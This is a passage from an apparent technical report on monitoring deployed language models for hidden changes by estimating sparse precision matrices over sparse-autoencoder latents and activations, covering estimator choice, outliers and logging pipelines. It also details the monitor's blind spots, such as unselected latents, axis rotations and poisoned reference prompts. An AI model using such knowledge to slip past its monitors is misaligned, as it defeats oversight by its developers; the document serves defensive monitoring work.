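The ratio stays the same if we replace x by Mx, where M is any invertible matrix. Each Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, so both determinants gain a factor of det(M)², which cancels. The second term doesn't change because xᵀMᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹Mx = xᵀΣ⁻¹x. In the A–B–C chain, if the A–B correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio averages about 0.105 per sample after the change. It would have the same average if we rotated the three features, rescaled them or applied any other invertible linear mixing.

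This invariance requires both matrices to be known. A monitor has to estimate them, and with few samples it must rely on Ω being sparse, but rotating a sparse Ω usually fills in its zeros. The graphical lasso, the standard estimator of a sparse Ω, also penalises the size of each entry, so measuring a feature on a different scale changes the estimate. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) describes a variant that penalises partial correlations instead, which removes the dependence on scale but not on rotation. Scaling every feature to variance one in the reference period is a simpler remedy.

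Other measures of change can also depend on how the variables are scaled. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) tracked small networks through training using Bures distance, a measure of how far apart two covariance matrices are. Rotating the hidden units did not affect the results. Rescaling them by factors between 0.5 and 2 left the networks' outputs unchanged but changed a measure of how winding the training path was by 2.4% on average.

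The map M must also be invertible. Selecting 200 of 4,096 coordinates is not invertible, so a change confined to the other 3,896 cannot be detected. And M must be the same before and after the change. If an update rotates the model's axes, Σ changes even though the outputs do not, and the monitor raises an alarm. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of the same design trained from different random starts differ mainly by such a rotation, as do successive checkpoints of one training run. Bakker and Louizos found that probes on raw coordinates performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. Fine-tuning probably rotates the axes much less than that. Rotation does not affect anchor angles within one layer or the norms of head outputs.

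### Features that cannot vary freely

For some choices of features, Σ has no inverse, so Ω doesn't exist. Layer normalization is one cause. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and rescales the result to a fixed length. Before the layer applies its learned scaling, the coordinates sum to zero on every input, so any one of them can be computed exactly from the others. This is hard to see in the plain correlations, because among 768 otherwise similar coordinates the constraint produces a correlation of only −1/767, or about −0.0013, between each pair.

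Many recent models use RMS normalization, which does not subtract the mean but still fixes the vector's length. Σ is then usually invertible, but the squares of the coordinates always add up to the same total. If one coordinate's mean square rises, others must fall, so a local change spreads to other coordinates. Reading the residual stream before normalization avoids both problems.

Another cause is taking more linear measurements of a vector than it has dimensions. The covariance matrix of linear readings from a d-dimensional vector has rank at most d. Gemma 3 1B, the model Chopra used, has 1,152 residual coordinates, so 2,000 linear probe scores from one layer would have a singular Σ. The covariance matrix of SAE latents can have rank above d because an SAE sets small values to zero, which is a nonlinear operation. Σ is also singular if a monitor includes a residual coordinate before a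 layer, the same coordinate after it, and the amount the layer added, because the second is always the sum of the other two.

TopK SAEs keep exactly k latents active at every token. If a monitor records only whether each latent is active, the entries for the whole dictionary always sum to k, so their covariance matrix is singular. Recording the latents' sizes generally removes this exact constraint, but a latent can still drop to zero because an unrelated one grew and replaced it in the top k. BatchTopK SAEs instead keep the largest latents across a whole batch, which would make one user's features depend on other users' requests. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, after training, developers convert these SAEs to JumpReLU form, which applies a fixed threshold. This suits a monitor better because each latent then depends only on the activation at its own token.

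Rare latents are also a problem. A latent that is never active in the reference period has zero variance, which makes Σ singular. Two independent latents that are each active in 1% of requests are active together in about one of every 10,000 requests, which is too seldom to estimate how they are related.

### Keeping or replacing the sparse autoencoder

An SAE's dictionary and thresholds come from one model's activations, so they may fit a fine-tuned version of that model poorly, as Chopra's results suggest. The operator can either freeze the old SAE or train a new one.

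A frozen SAE applies the same calculation to both models, so any difference in its latents comes from the activations. How well it describes the new model varies. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs from a middle layer worked well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not Gemma v1 2B. They also failed on tokens with unusually large activations (fewer than 1% of tokens), such as the beginning-of-text marker. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports good transfer to an instruction-tuned diffusion language model (one that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right) at every layer tested except the deepest.

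Reinforcement learning may disturb the dictionary less. In *SAEPO* (2026), 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active latents of Qwen3-1.7B-Base were still among the top 1,000 after training on mathematics or code. This suggests frequently active latents remain usable as features, but it doesn't show whether their covariances stayed the same.

A newly trained SAE describes the new model better but gives a different set of variables. Latent 500 in the new dictionary need not correspond to latent 500 in the old one. Chen and colleagues note that the features a TopK SAE learns depend heavily on the random seed, so retraining can change them even when the model hasn't changed. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this happens because a continuous concept can be divided into latents in many equally good ways. Comparing Ω between two separately trained SAEs therefore makes little sense unless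 the operator can match their latents.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which avoid the matching problem by learning one shared dictionary for both models. A crosscoder requires activations from both, so it can help compare two known versions but can't monitor for an update that hasn't happened yet. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) instead fits an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) between two residual streams and uses it to transfer an SAE from one model to the other. This is risky for a covariance monitor, because a map fitted to make the new activations resemble the old ones may remove the change the monitor should detect.

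### Tokens, positions and averages

A request produces one activation vector per token, so the operator must decide what counts as a sample. Using every token gives the most data, but neighbouring tokens depend on one another, and a 10,000-token document counts a hundred times as much as a 100-token question.

Averaging over a request's tokens gives each request equal weight but changes what the monitor measures. Let B be the covariance of the requests' underlying averages and W the covariance between tokens within a request. If tokens vary independently around their request's average, single tokens have covariance B + W and averages over n tokens have covariance B + W/n. Suppose two features each have variance 0.3 between requests and 0.7 within them, and their covariance is 0.2 between requests and −0.5 within them. Their correlation is −0.3 across single tokens, but 0.195 / 0.307, or about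 +0.64, across averages of 100 tokens. Both figures are correct, but the first describes individual tokens and the second describes request averages. Because W is divided by n, Σ will also change if users start sending longer prompts, even with the same model and topics.

Whether two concepts appear together also depends on the unit of text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds separate graphs of latents that occur together in a sentence, a paragraph or a chapter. Two latents that never occur in the same sentence may occur together in most chapters, so an edge is meaningful only if the unit is stated.

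Averages can also dilute brief signals. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that some probes worked poorly on long inputs, and designed one that takes the highest-scoring token instead. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that taking the maximum is more sensitive to outliers than averaging. The maximum also tends to grow with the length of the text, because there are more tokens to choose from. To study relationships within a request, the operator can compute a covariance matrix for each request, as the probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) do, but each sample is then a whole matrix.

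The last token of the prompt is a common compromise, and Duan's probes used it. In a chat model, this token is often the same formatting marker in every request, so differences between samples come from the context rather than the token itself.

Prompt tokens are also less affected by server settings such as batch size. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and varied only the batch size. At the last prompt token, the activation vectors changed by about 1% of their length. By the twentieth generated token, 25% of the paired runs were on different tokens, because rounding had changed an earlier word. Collecting activations from generated text would therefore add variation unrelated to weights or inputs.

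### Live traffic, stored prompts and storage

With live traffic, a detected change could come from the model, its inputs or both. A fixed prompt set isolates changes in the model but can't detect a shift in what users ask. It also limits the sample size, because repeating a prompt gives almost the same activations. Running 1,000 prompts ten times effectively provides only 1,000 samples.

The stored prompts also need protection. Shire and Kim reset their probes' thresholds using 1,000 stored prompts that were supposed to be harmless. When they replaced 1% of these with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the reset probes detected at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A covariance estimate works differently from a threshold, but a few extreme samples can distort it too.

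Collecting activations from a live server is error-prone. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a tool that does this for vLLM, a widely used serving program. vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one array and changes the arrangement at every step, so the tool must work out which row belongs to which request. For Llama-type models, vLLM's layers return two arrays whose sum is the residual stream, so a recorder that saves only the first gets the feed-forward block's output instead. If a software update changed this format, a monitor that didn't account for it would wrongly report a change in the model.

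Each request has its own queue with room for 32 entries. When a queue is full, the tool by default discards the oldest activations so that users don't have to wait. This mostly affects long requests and busy periods, so the loss is not random. Recording only one vector per request avoids the loss because the queue never fills.

Saving 200 features instead of the full activation vector also reduces storage. A vector of 4,096 four-byte numbers takes about 16 kilobytes, so a million requests a day would take 16 gigabytes, or 16 terabytes if the operator saved vectors for 1,000 tokens from each request. With 200 features and one vector per request, a day's data takes 0.8 gigabytes. The operator could instead keep only hourly sums of the features and their products, which are enough to compute Σ, but then could not examine individual samples or date a change more precisely than to the hour.

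Hourly sums also protect privacy better than individual activation vectors, which reveal something about the text that produced them. Duan's probes detected whether a prompt contained personal information, with a median AUC of 0.85, so deleting the text doesn't make the remaining vectors anonymous. Kramár and colleagues used user traffic with personal information removed. To keep that information out of the activations, it has to be removed before the model processes the text.

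### A configuration with 200 features

The numerical examples from here on use p = 200 SAE latents from one middle layer, with one vector per request. The operator trained the SAE, which has a fixed threshold, on the original model and then froze it. For each request, the monitor averages each latent over all the prompt's tokens except the first, which has unusually large activations. The averages contain fewer zeros than a single token's activations would, but they depend somewhat on prompt length, so the monitor records the length too.

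The operator chooses the 200 latents using only data from the reference period. It would be reasonable to require each latent to be active in at least 5% of requests, and to drop one of any two that correlate above 0.95. Taking all the latents from a single layer avoids near-duplicates from neighbouring layers. The 200 latents form 19,900 pairs, so Ω has 20,100 separate entries including the diagonal, compared with 8,390,656 for 4,096 residual coordinates.

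Nobody has tested this configuration on a deployed model. Its main weakness is that it would leave out 16,184 of the latents in a 16,384-latent SAE, and the latents that change most could easily be among them. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), for example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of latents. Adding a few latents or probe scores for behaviours the operator particularly cares about would reduce the risk, provided the operator chooses them before looking for a change.

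## Checking activations against the Gaussian model

Activations differ in several ways from the normal distribution that most change-point methods assume. A few residual-stream values are enormous, SAE latents are zero most of the time, and a deployed model handles many topics, each with its own distribution. Preprocessing fixes only some of these problems, so the operator should check which ones the reference data has.

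### Massive activations

In most language models, a few residual-stream coordinates take huge values at one or two token positions, usually the first. A common rule calls a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median absolute value at the same token. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 open models and found massive activations in 20 of them. The sizes vary widely:

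| Model | Largest value | Median size at that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | about 570 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | about 280 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the rule only because the other coordinates at that token are large too.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, also measured a maximum near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Part of this gap is probably because they recorded activations only at selected words, which leaves out the special marker that Llama's tokenizer places before the first word. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured values of about 300 at the first position in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out the first position, as the 200-latent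 configuration does, therefore avoids most massive activations, though some models also have them at full stops and line breaks.

Raman and colleagues distinguish massive activations from channel-wise outliers, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Leaving out one token position does not remove these outliers.

The affected coordinates depend on the training run. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds, and no two shared any of their three largest coordinates. In one of the models they trained themselves, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated texts. An operator therefore has to identify the affected coordinates separately for each model, but a small sample of text is enough.

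Fine-tuning seems to change massive activations very little. Chen, Tian and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The peak activation stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5B model and went from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7B model, but fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32B model. The middle layers were almost unchanged in all three. If massive activations dominate a covariance matrix, the matrix could look stable even though the rest of the model has changed.

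### How one token can dominate a covariance matrix

If two features are independent with variance one at 999 tokens, but both equal 100 at one more token, that token adds 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 to their covariance and to each variance. Their correlation over all 1,000 tokens is then 10/11, or 0.91. If an update raises the correlation at those 999 tokens from 0 to 0.5, the overall correlation rises only from 0.91 to about 0.95.

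Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this result. Let c be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors align with it. One direction then holds at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

of the total sum of squares. If the first of 1,000 vectors has length 100 and the rest have length 1, c is about 10, and the share is at least 91% even when α is zero. The theorem concerns data without the mean subtracted. Subtracting it removes only about a thousandth of the first token's contribution here, so the covariance matrix has the same problem.

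An intervention supports this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first layer's feed-forward block in Llama-3-8B from writing to the first token. That token's activation vector was then at most twice as long as those of the other tokens, and variation in the middle layers no longer collapsed into one direction.

The problem also occurs at later tokens. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, a 2026 paper on activations at the last prompt token, one principal component held 92.2% of the variance at layer 12 and correlated almost perfectly with the length of the activation vector. Scaling every vector to length one reduced the leading component's share to 26.1%.

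Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found less concentration in individual coordinates. On average across eight models, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance and the top five about 19%. Yet in the middle layers of all eight models, nearly all the variance lay along one direction. A direction can involve many coordinates, so an operator should check the leading principal component as well as the largest coordinates.

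Averaging over a request's tokens doesn't solve the problem if the first token is included. Raman and colleagues report values of about −328 and −303 at the first position for two coordinates of Llama-3.2-3B. These values contribute −6.6 and −6.1 to an average over 50 tokens, and −0.66 and −0.61 to an average over 500. Both averages would depend mainly on prompt length, so they would correlate strongly whatever the text was about.

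### What a zero in Ω still means

Without normality, a zero in Ω still means zero partial correlation, but the two features need not be independent given the others.

The multivariate t distribution is a simple example. To draw a sample from it, we draw a normal vector X and one positive random number τ, then divide every entry of X by √τ. When τ is small, all the features are large together. Lower values of the parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom, make this happen more often and give the distribution heavier tails.

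Suppose X contains two independent features with variance one, and ν = 5. The two resulting features are uncorrelated, so their entry in Ω is zero. *Robust graphical modeling of gene networks using classical and alternative T-distributions* (Finegold and Drton, 2010) derives a formula for the variance of one feature when the other equals y, which here is (5 + y²)/4. The variance is 1.25 when y = 0 and 3.5 when y = 3. Knowing one feature therefore tells us how widely the other varies but doesn't help predict its sign. Activations whose overall length varies from prompt to prompt would behave similarly.

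Finegold and Drton proved that in this model, the best prediction of a feature, in terms of mean squared error, still needs only its neighbours in the graph. If each feature has its own τ, a missing edge (a zero in the precision matrix of X) doesn't guarantee even a zero partial correlation between the two observed features.

An operator could fit a t distribution instead of a normal one to limit the influence of extreme samples. The fitting algorithm gives each sample the weight (ν + p)/(ν + δ), where δ is the sample's squared distance from the mean, measured using the estimated scale matrix. With p = 200 features and ν = 5 degrees of freedom, a typical sample has δ near 200 and a weight near 1. If one feature lies 40 standard deviations from its predicted value, δ rises to about 1,800 and the weight falls to 0.11, so the algorithm largely discards the other 199 values as well. *Robust Bayesian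 inference of networks using Dirichlet t-distributions* (2012) argues that using one scale for all of a sample's features is of little use with very many variables, and proposes models between that and a separate scale for every feature.

### Dropping and clipping outliers

The simplest fix is to drop the first token and any known outlier dimensions. This removes the largest values but also discards information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions help language models favour frequent tokens, so a change in them could matter. The operator could monitor each of these dimensions on its own.

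Clipping keeps the coordinate but limits its range. Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five highest-variance coordinates to within three standard deviations of their means. In the two-feature example, the extreme token raises the standard deviation to about 3.3, so clipping reduces its value from 100 to about 10. The false correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.09. Some remains because the outlier inflated the standard deviation used to set the limit. A limit based on the median and quartiles would work better.

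Clipping doesn't correct skewness or remove zeros, and it hides any change beyond the limits. The operator should set the limits in the reference period and keep them fixed, because recomputing them for each window could itself change the covariances.

### Transforming each feature

Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009) introduced the nonparanormal model, also called a Gaussian copula, in *The Nonparanormal*. It allows features that aren't normal, but assumes that they become jointly normal when each is transformed by some increasing function. If this assumption holds and the functions are smooth, a zero in the precision matrix of the transformed features again means that the corresponding two original features are independent given all the others.

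The method has three steps:

1. For each feature, replace every value by the share of samples at or below it.
2. Limit these shares to between δ and 1 − δ, and convert each to the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the converted values and estimate a sparse Ω from it.

Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman set δ = 1/(4n^(1/4)√(π ln n)), which is about 0.0046 for 10,000 samples. The corresponding normal quantiles are ±2.6, so an activation of 8,000 becomes 2.6, like every other value in the top 0.46%.

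This fixes skewed features and isolated outliers, but the operator also has to decide when to fit the transformation. Refitting it in each window gives every feature roughly the same mean and variance, so only changes in the dependence between features remain visible. Keeping the reference transformation also reveals changes in a single feature's distribution, but a shift in a feature's mean can then affect the estimated covariances unless the operator recentres each window.

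### Using ranks

Rank correlations avoid the transformation altogether. Kendall's tau compares every pair of samples. It is the share of pairs in which two features differ in the same direction, minus the share in which they differ in opposite directions. For nonparanormal data, the correlation between the transformed features is

sin(πτ/2),

where τ is now Kendall's tau. In the A–B–C chain, A and C have a correlation of 0.36 and a tau of about 0.234, and sin(π × 0.234 / 2) gives back 0.36. Liu, Han and colleagues (2012), in *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models*, proved that estimates of Ω from these correlations become accurate as fast, with increasing sample size, as the best estimates from truly normal data. In their simulations, normal quantiles were slightly more accurate when few values were contaminated, and ranks were much more accurate when many were.

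One sample has little influence on tau. Changing one sample out of 1,000 moves tau by at most 0.004, and a change of that size moves the converted correlation by about 0.006 when tau is near zero. In the earlier example, one token moved the ordinary correlation from 0 to 0.91.

The conversion also works for the multivariate t distribution. Given the scales of two samples, their difference is normal, with every feature multiplied by the same positive number, which doesn't change any signs. A zero in the resulting Ω still doesn't imply independence, because the data still follow a t distribution.

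The matrix of converted correlations may have negative eigenvalues, which a valid correlation matrix cannot have. Some graphical lasso algorithms then fail. The usual remedy is to replace the matrix with a nearby valid one.

### Features with many zeros

An SAE that keeps 64 of 16,384 latents active on each token leaves each latent at zero on 99.6% of tokens on average, so the activations are far from Gaussian. Averaging over a request leaves fewer zeros, but many can remain. If a latent were active independently on 0.4% of tokens, its average would still be zero in about two thirds of 100-token requests.

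Zeros create ties, which make the simple conversion from tau inaccurate. Suppose two latents are identical and both are zero on 90% of samples. In 81% of sample pairs, both samples are zero and therefore tied. Tau is then only 0.19, and sin(π × 0.19 / 2) gives a correlation of 0.29 instead of 1. Converting the activations to normal quantiles doesn't fix this, because all the zeros receive the same quantile.

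Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, extended the Gaussian copula to such data. Their truncated model assumes that each feature has a hidden continuous value, which we observe only when it exceeds a cutoff and otherwise see as zero. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Compute Kendall's tau for every pair of features, counting ties as zero.
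2. Estimate each cutoff as the normal quantile of the feature's share of zeros. With 90% zeros, this is 1.28.
3. For each pair, find the hidden correlation that would produce the observed tau with those cutoffs. The function linking the two is called a bridge function, and inverting it requires a numerical search.
4. Replace the result by a nearby valid correlation matrix, then mix in 1% of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse.

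The paper's numbered summary uses the share of nonzero values in step 2, which would reverse the sign of the cutoff. Its derivation uses the share of zeros, as does *Multivariate Functional Principal Component Analysis for Mixed-Type mHealth Data* (2026). The method has bridge functions for on/off features and for pairs of different types, so one matrix can combine SAE latents with continuous probe scores. With 200 features, step 3 requires 19,900 searches.

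The truncated model suits SAEs with fixed thresholds, at least for single tokens, because each latent is zero when a continuous input falls below a cutoff. It fits TopK SAEs less well, since a latent can also be zero because other latents were larger. Even when the model holds, a zero in Ω means only that two hidden values are independent given the other hidden values. The two observed latents can still be dependent given the other observed latents, because a latent observed as zero doesn't reveal its exact hidden value.

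Negative relationships between rare latents are especially hard to estimate. If two latents are each active in 10% of requests, the expected number of joint activations in 10,000 requests is about 100 if they are independent, about 2.4 if their hidden correlation is −0.6, and zero if it is −1. Correlations of −0.6 and −1 are therefore barely distinguishable in the data. For this reason, the theory requires bounded cutoffs, which rules out latents that are almost never active.

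An operator who runs the SAE can also record each latent's input before the threshold. These values are continuous, so ordinary ranks work. But they include variation below the threshold, which the SAE treats as noise, so an edge between two of these inputs does not necessarily mean that the concepts occur together. This option is worth testing against the truncated model, and no published comparison seems to exist.

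### On/off and mixed models

If the operator mainly cares which concepts occur together, each latent can become 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The Ising model assigns a set of these values a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_j a_j x_j + Σ_{j<k} b_jk x_j x_k),

where the Σ signs denote sums. If b_jk is zero, features j and k are independent given the rest, with no assumption of normality. The exact likelihood for 200 features requires a sum over 2²⁰⁰ combinations, so analysts usually predict each feature from the others by logistic regression. The model ignores how strongly a latent is active, so it would miss an update that doubled a latent's size without changing when it appears.

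*Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression* (2016) describes a hurdle model, a mixed model that represents both whether a gene is active and, if so, how strongly. An edge between two genes can reflect a relationship between their on/off states, between their expression levels, or between one gene's state and the other's level. In simulations, the model detected relationships more sensitively than existing methods, even when the data departed from its assumptions.

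Both models are harder to use for monitoring because neither is summarised by a single Ω. The change-point methods described so far would need a different test statistic, and the hurdle model has several parameters to estimate per pair instead of one.

### Mixtures of topics

Transforming features one at a time cannot make a mixture of topics jointly Gaussian. Suppose half the requests are about code and half about law, and two features are each standard normal within both topics but correlate at 0.6 in code and −0.6 in law. Each feature is also standard normal over all requests, so the nonparanormal transformation leaves it unchanged. The overall correlation is zero, yet the features are dependent. A change in the share of code requests also alters Σ, even if the model stays the same.

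Activations may well be roughly normal within each concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined neuron activations separately for each concept and found an average skewness near 0 and an average kurtosis (the mean fourth power of a standardised feature) near 3, as for a normal distribution. If so, much of the departure from normality in mixed traffic could come from combining concepts. The study looked at neurons one at a time, so it doesn't establish joint normality within a concept.

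Fitting a separate Ω for each topic would address the mixture but leave fewer samples for each estimate. Subtracting each topic's mean requires fewer samples and removes correlations caused by differing means, but it would have no effect in the example because the means are already equal.

### Diagnostics

The operator can run these checks on the reference data before choosing a repair, and again afterwards:

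| Check | Value for normal data | What a departure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of each feature | 3 | Higher: outliers or many zeros. Lower: possibly separate topics |
| Share of exact zeros | 0 | A truncated copula or an on/off model may be needed |
| Variance held by the top 1% of coordinates and by the leading component | No fixed value | A large share points to massive activations or varying vector length |
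| Kurtosis of each feature's residual after regression on the others | 3 | The features are not jointly normal |
| Correlation between a squared residual and the squares of the other features | 0 | A shared scale or a mixture of topics |

The operator should compute kurtosis for each coordinate separately. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 271 at layer 11 of a transformer, where the top 1% of coordinates held 55% of the sum of squares. If such a figure pools all the coordinates, differences in scale can explain part of it. For example, if every coordinate were normal, but 1% had a standard deviation of 11 and the rest had a standard deviation of 1, that 1% would also hold 55% of the sum of squares, and the pooled kurtosis would be about 91. Scaling each coordinate to variance one would remove the effect of these scale differences, but not heavy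 tails within a coordinate.

A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove normality either. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the counterexample of a feature that is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its kurtosis is exactly 3, but the share of zeros shows that it isn't normal. Combining coordinates can also hide non-normality. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves that if d independent coordinates have the same kurtosis, combining them evenly divides the kurtosis's excess over 3 by d. Principal components and request averages may therefore look more normal than the activations they are computed from.

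The residual checks test features jointly. For normal data, each feature's residual is normal and its spread doesn't depend on the other features. In the code and law example, the regression slope is zero, so the residual is the feature itself and has a kurtosis of 3. But the squares of the two features correlate at 0.36, which reveals the mixture. The same check detects the shared scale of a t distribution. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) uses a single joint measure, Mardia's kurtosis, which is the average of (xᵀΩx)² over centred samples x. The paper divides it by p(p + 2) so that it equals 1 for normal data. With 200 features and 1,000 samples, this index cannot exceed about 5 however heavy the tails are, so it is better at detecting a departure from normality than at measuring its size.

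With enough samples, a formal test rejects normality for almost any real feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* instead sets a tolerance of 10% on the distance between the observed distribution and a normal one. A tolerance is more useful here too, but the right value depends on how much non-normality affects the monitor's false-alarm rate. In the 200-latent configuration, a latent can be zero in up to 95% of requests, so the check on the share of zeros will probably fail first. If it fails, the truncated copula is the natural fix to try.

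## Estimating the reference precision matrix

The monitor compares new samples with a reference precision matrix Ω, which the operator must estimate from the reference period. The estimate starts from Σ̂, the covariance or correlation matrix of the reference samples, computed from the features or their ranks. Inverting Σ̂ directly works well only with many more samples than features. With fewer samples, the operator needs an estimator that assumes something about Ω, usually that it is sparse.

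### Errors in the plain inverse

If the number of samples n is smaller than the number of features p, Σ̂ has no inverse, but the errors become serious well before that point. Suppose the features are independent with variance one, so the true covariance matrix has all eigenvalues equal to 1. When p is large, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ range from about (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². With p/n = 0.5, that is 0.086 to 2.91. Inversion magnifies the error in the smallest eigenvalue most, turning 0.086 into almost 12 when the correct value is 1. Collecting more samples doesn't help if p grows in proportion, because neither the eigenvalues nor the eigenvectors of Σ̂ then converge to the true ones (Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues, 2008, *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*).

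For a monitor, this error looks like a change. Many tests use xᵀΩ̂x, the squared distance of a centred sample x from the mean, where Ω̂ is the estimate of Ω. If Ω̂ is the plain inverse of Σ̂, this distance averages exactly p over the reference samples, whatever the data. On new Gaussian samples from the same distribution, it averages p × n/(n − p − 1). For 200 features:

| Reference samples | Eigenvalues of Σ̂ (true value 1) | Eigenvalues of the inverse | Average distance of new samples (reference: 200) |
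|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.34 to 11.7 | 402 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 to 2.09 | 0.48 to 3.27 | 250 |
| 5,300 | 0.65 to 1.43 | 0.70 to 1.54 | 208 |
| 149,000 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 200.3 |

With 400 reference samples, the distance would double as soon as monitoring began, even though nothing had changed.

### The graphical lasso

The graphical lasso chooses the Ω that maximises

log det Ω − tr(Σ̂Ω) − λ Σ_{j≠k} |Ω_jk|,

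where the last Σ denotes a sum. The trace tr(Σ̂Ω) is the average of xᵀΩx over the reference samples. On its own, this term would favour making Ω as small as possible. The log determinant prevents that, because it falls towards minus infinity as Ω approaches a matrix without an inverse. Together the two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood, apart from constants, and the plain inverse maximises them. The last term charges λ for each unit of size in the off-diagonal entries, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Some versions also penalise the diagonal. Ravikumar and colleagues leave it out, and show that there is exactly one solution for any positive λ, even with fewer samples than features, as long as every feature varies.

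The penalty biases the estimate. Each off-diagonal entry of the implied covariance, Ω̂⁻¹, can differ from the corresponding entry of Σ̂ by at most λ, and it differs by exactly λ wherever the estimate has an edge. In the A–B–C chain with unlimited data, Σ̂ = Σ. With λ = 0.1, the graphical lasso lowers the A–B and B–C correlations from 0.6 to 0.5. The A–C correlation would then have to be 0.25 for there to be no A–C edge, but the method can lower it only from 0.36 to 0.26. The estimate therefore includes a false A–C edge, with a partial correlation of about 0.013. Raising λ to 0.2 removes the false edge, but the estimated partial correlation of A and B is then 0.37 instead of 0.51.

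Ravikumar and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming irrepresentability, which roughly means that pairs without an edge must not be too closely related to pairs with one. An operator can't check this without knowing Ω. If the assumption holds and the data have light tails, the error in Ω̂ is of order d√(log p / n), where d is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row. If the tails are heavier and only the fourth moments are bounded, p replaces log p. With 200 features, this changes 5.3 to 200, so the same accuracy would require roughly 38 times as many samples, ignoring constants. This is a good reason to deal with outliers before estimating Ω.

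### Neighbourhood regression and CLIME

In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead predict each feature from all the others using a lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. *Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026) explains that the coefficient of feature k in the regression for feature j corresponds to −Ω_jk/Ω_jj, so a zero coefficient means no edge. In the chain, the exact regression for A has a coefficient of 0.6 on B and zero on C, and the regression for B has a coefficient of 0.44 on A. The partial correlation of A and B is the square root of 0.6 × 0.44, or 0.51.

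With limited data, the regression for A may include B while the regression for B leaves out A, and the operator must decide whether one inclusion is enough to count as an edge. The method also finds only the graph, so the values in Ω have to be estimated separately. The operator can do this by refitting each regression on only the selected neighbours, without a penalty, but the resulting matrix may have negative eigenvalues.

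*A Constrained ℓ1 Minimization Approach to Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation* (Cai, Liu and Luo, 2011) introduced CLIME. It finds the matrix Ω with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which every entry of Σ̂Ω is within λ of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, so Ω is approximately an inverse of Σ̂. Each column is computed by solving a separate linear programme, so the result may not be symmetric. Where entries (i, j) and (j, i) differ, CLIME uses the one with the smaller absolute value for both.

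| Method | Main assumptions | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical lasso | Sparse Ω, irrepresentability, light tails for the fast rate | One convex problem | A valid precision matrix |
| Neighbourhood regression | Sparse Ω, a similar condition on each regression | p separate regressions | A graph; the values need a second step |
| CLIME | Sparse Ω with bounded column sums | p linear programmes | A matrix that is very probably valid; finding edges needs an extra threshold |

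Cai and colleagues prove, without assuming irrepresentability, that CLIME's error is also of order d√(log p / n). The rate still holds for heavier tails if enough moments are bounded. With exact data from the chain, neither CLIME nor neighbourhood regression produces a false A–C edge at any λ small enough to keep the true edges. At λ = 0.1, CLIME estimates the A–B partial correlation at 0.46. CLIME's weakness is that the λ in the theory depends on the largest column sum of Ω, which is unknown. *Estimating Sparse Precision Matrix* (2012) proposes an adaptive version, ACLIME.

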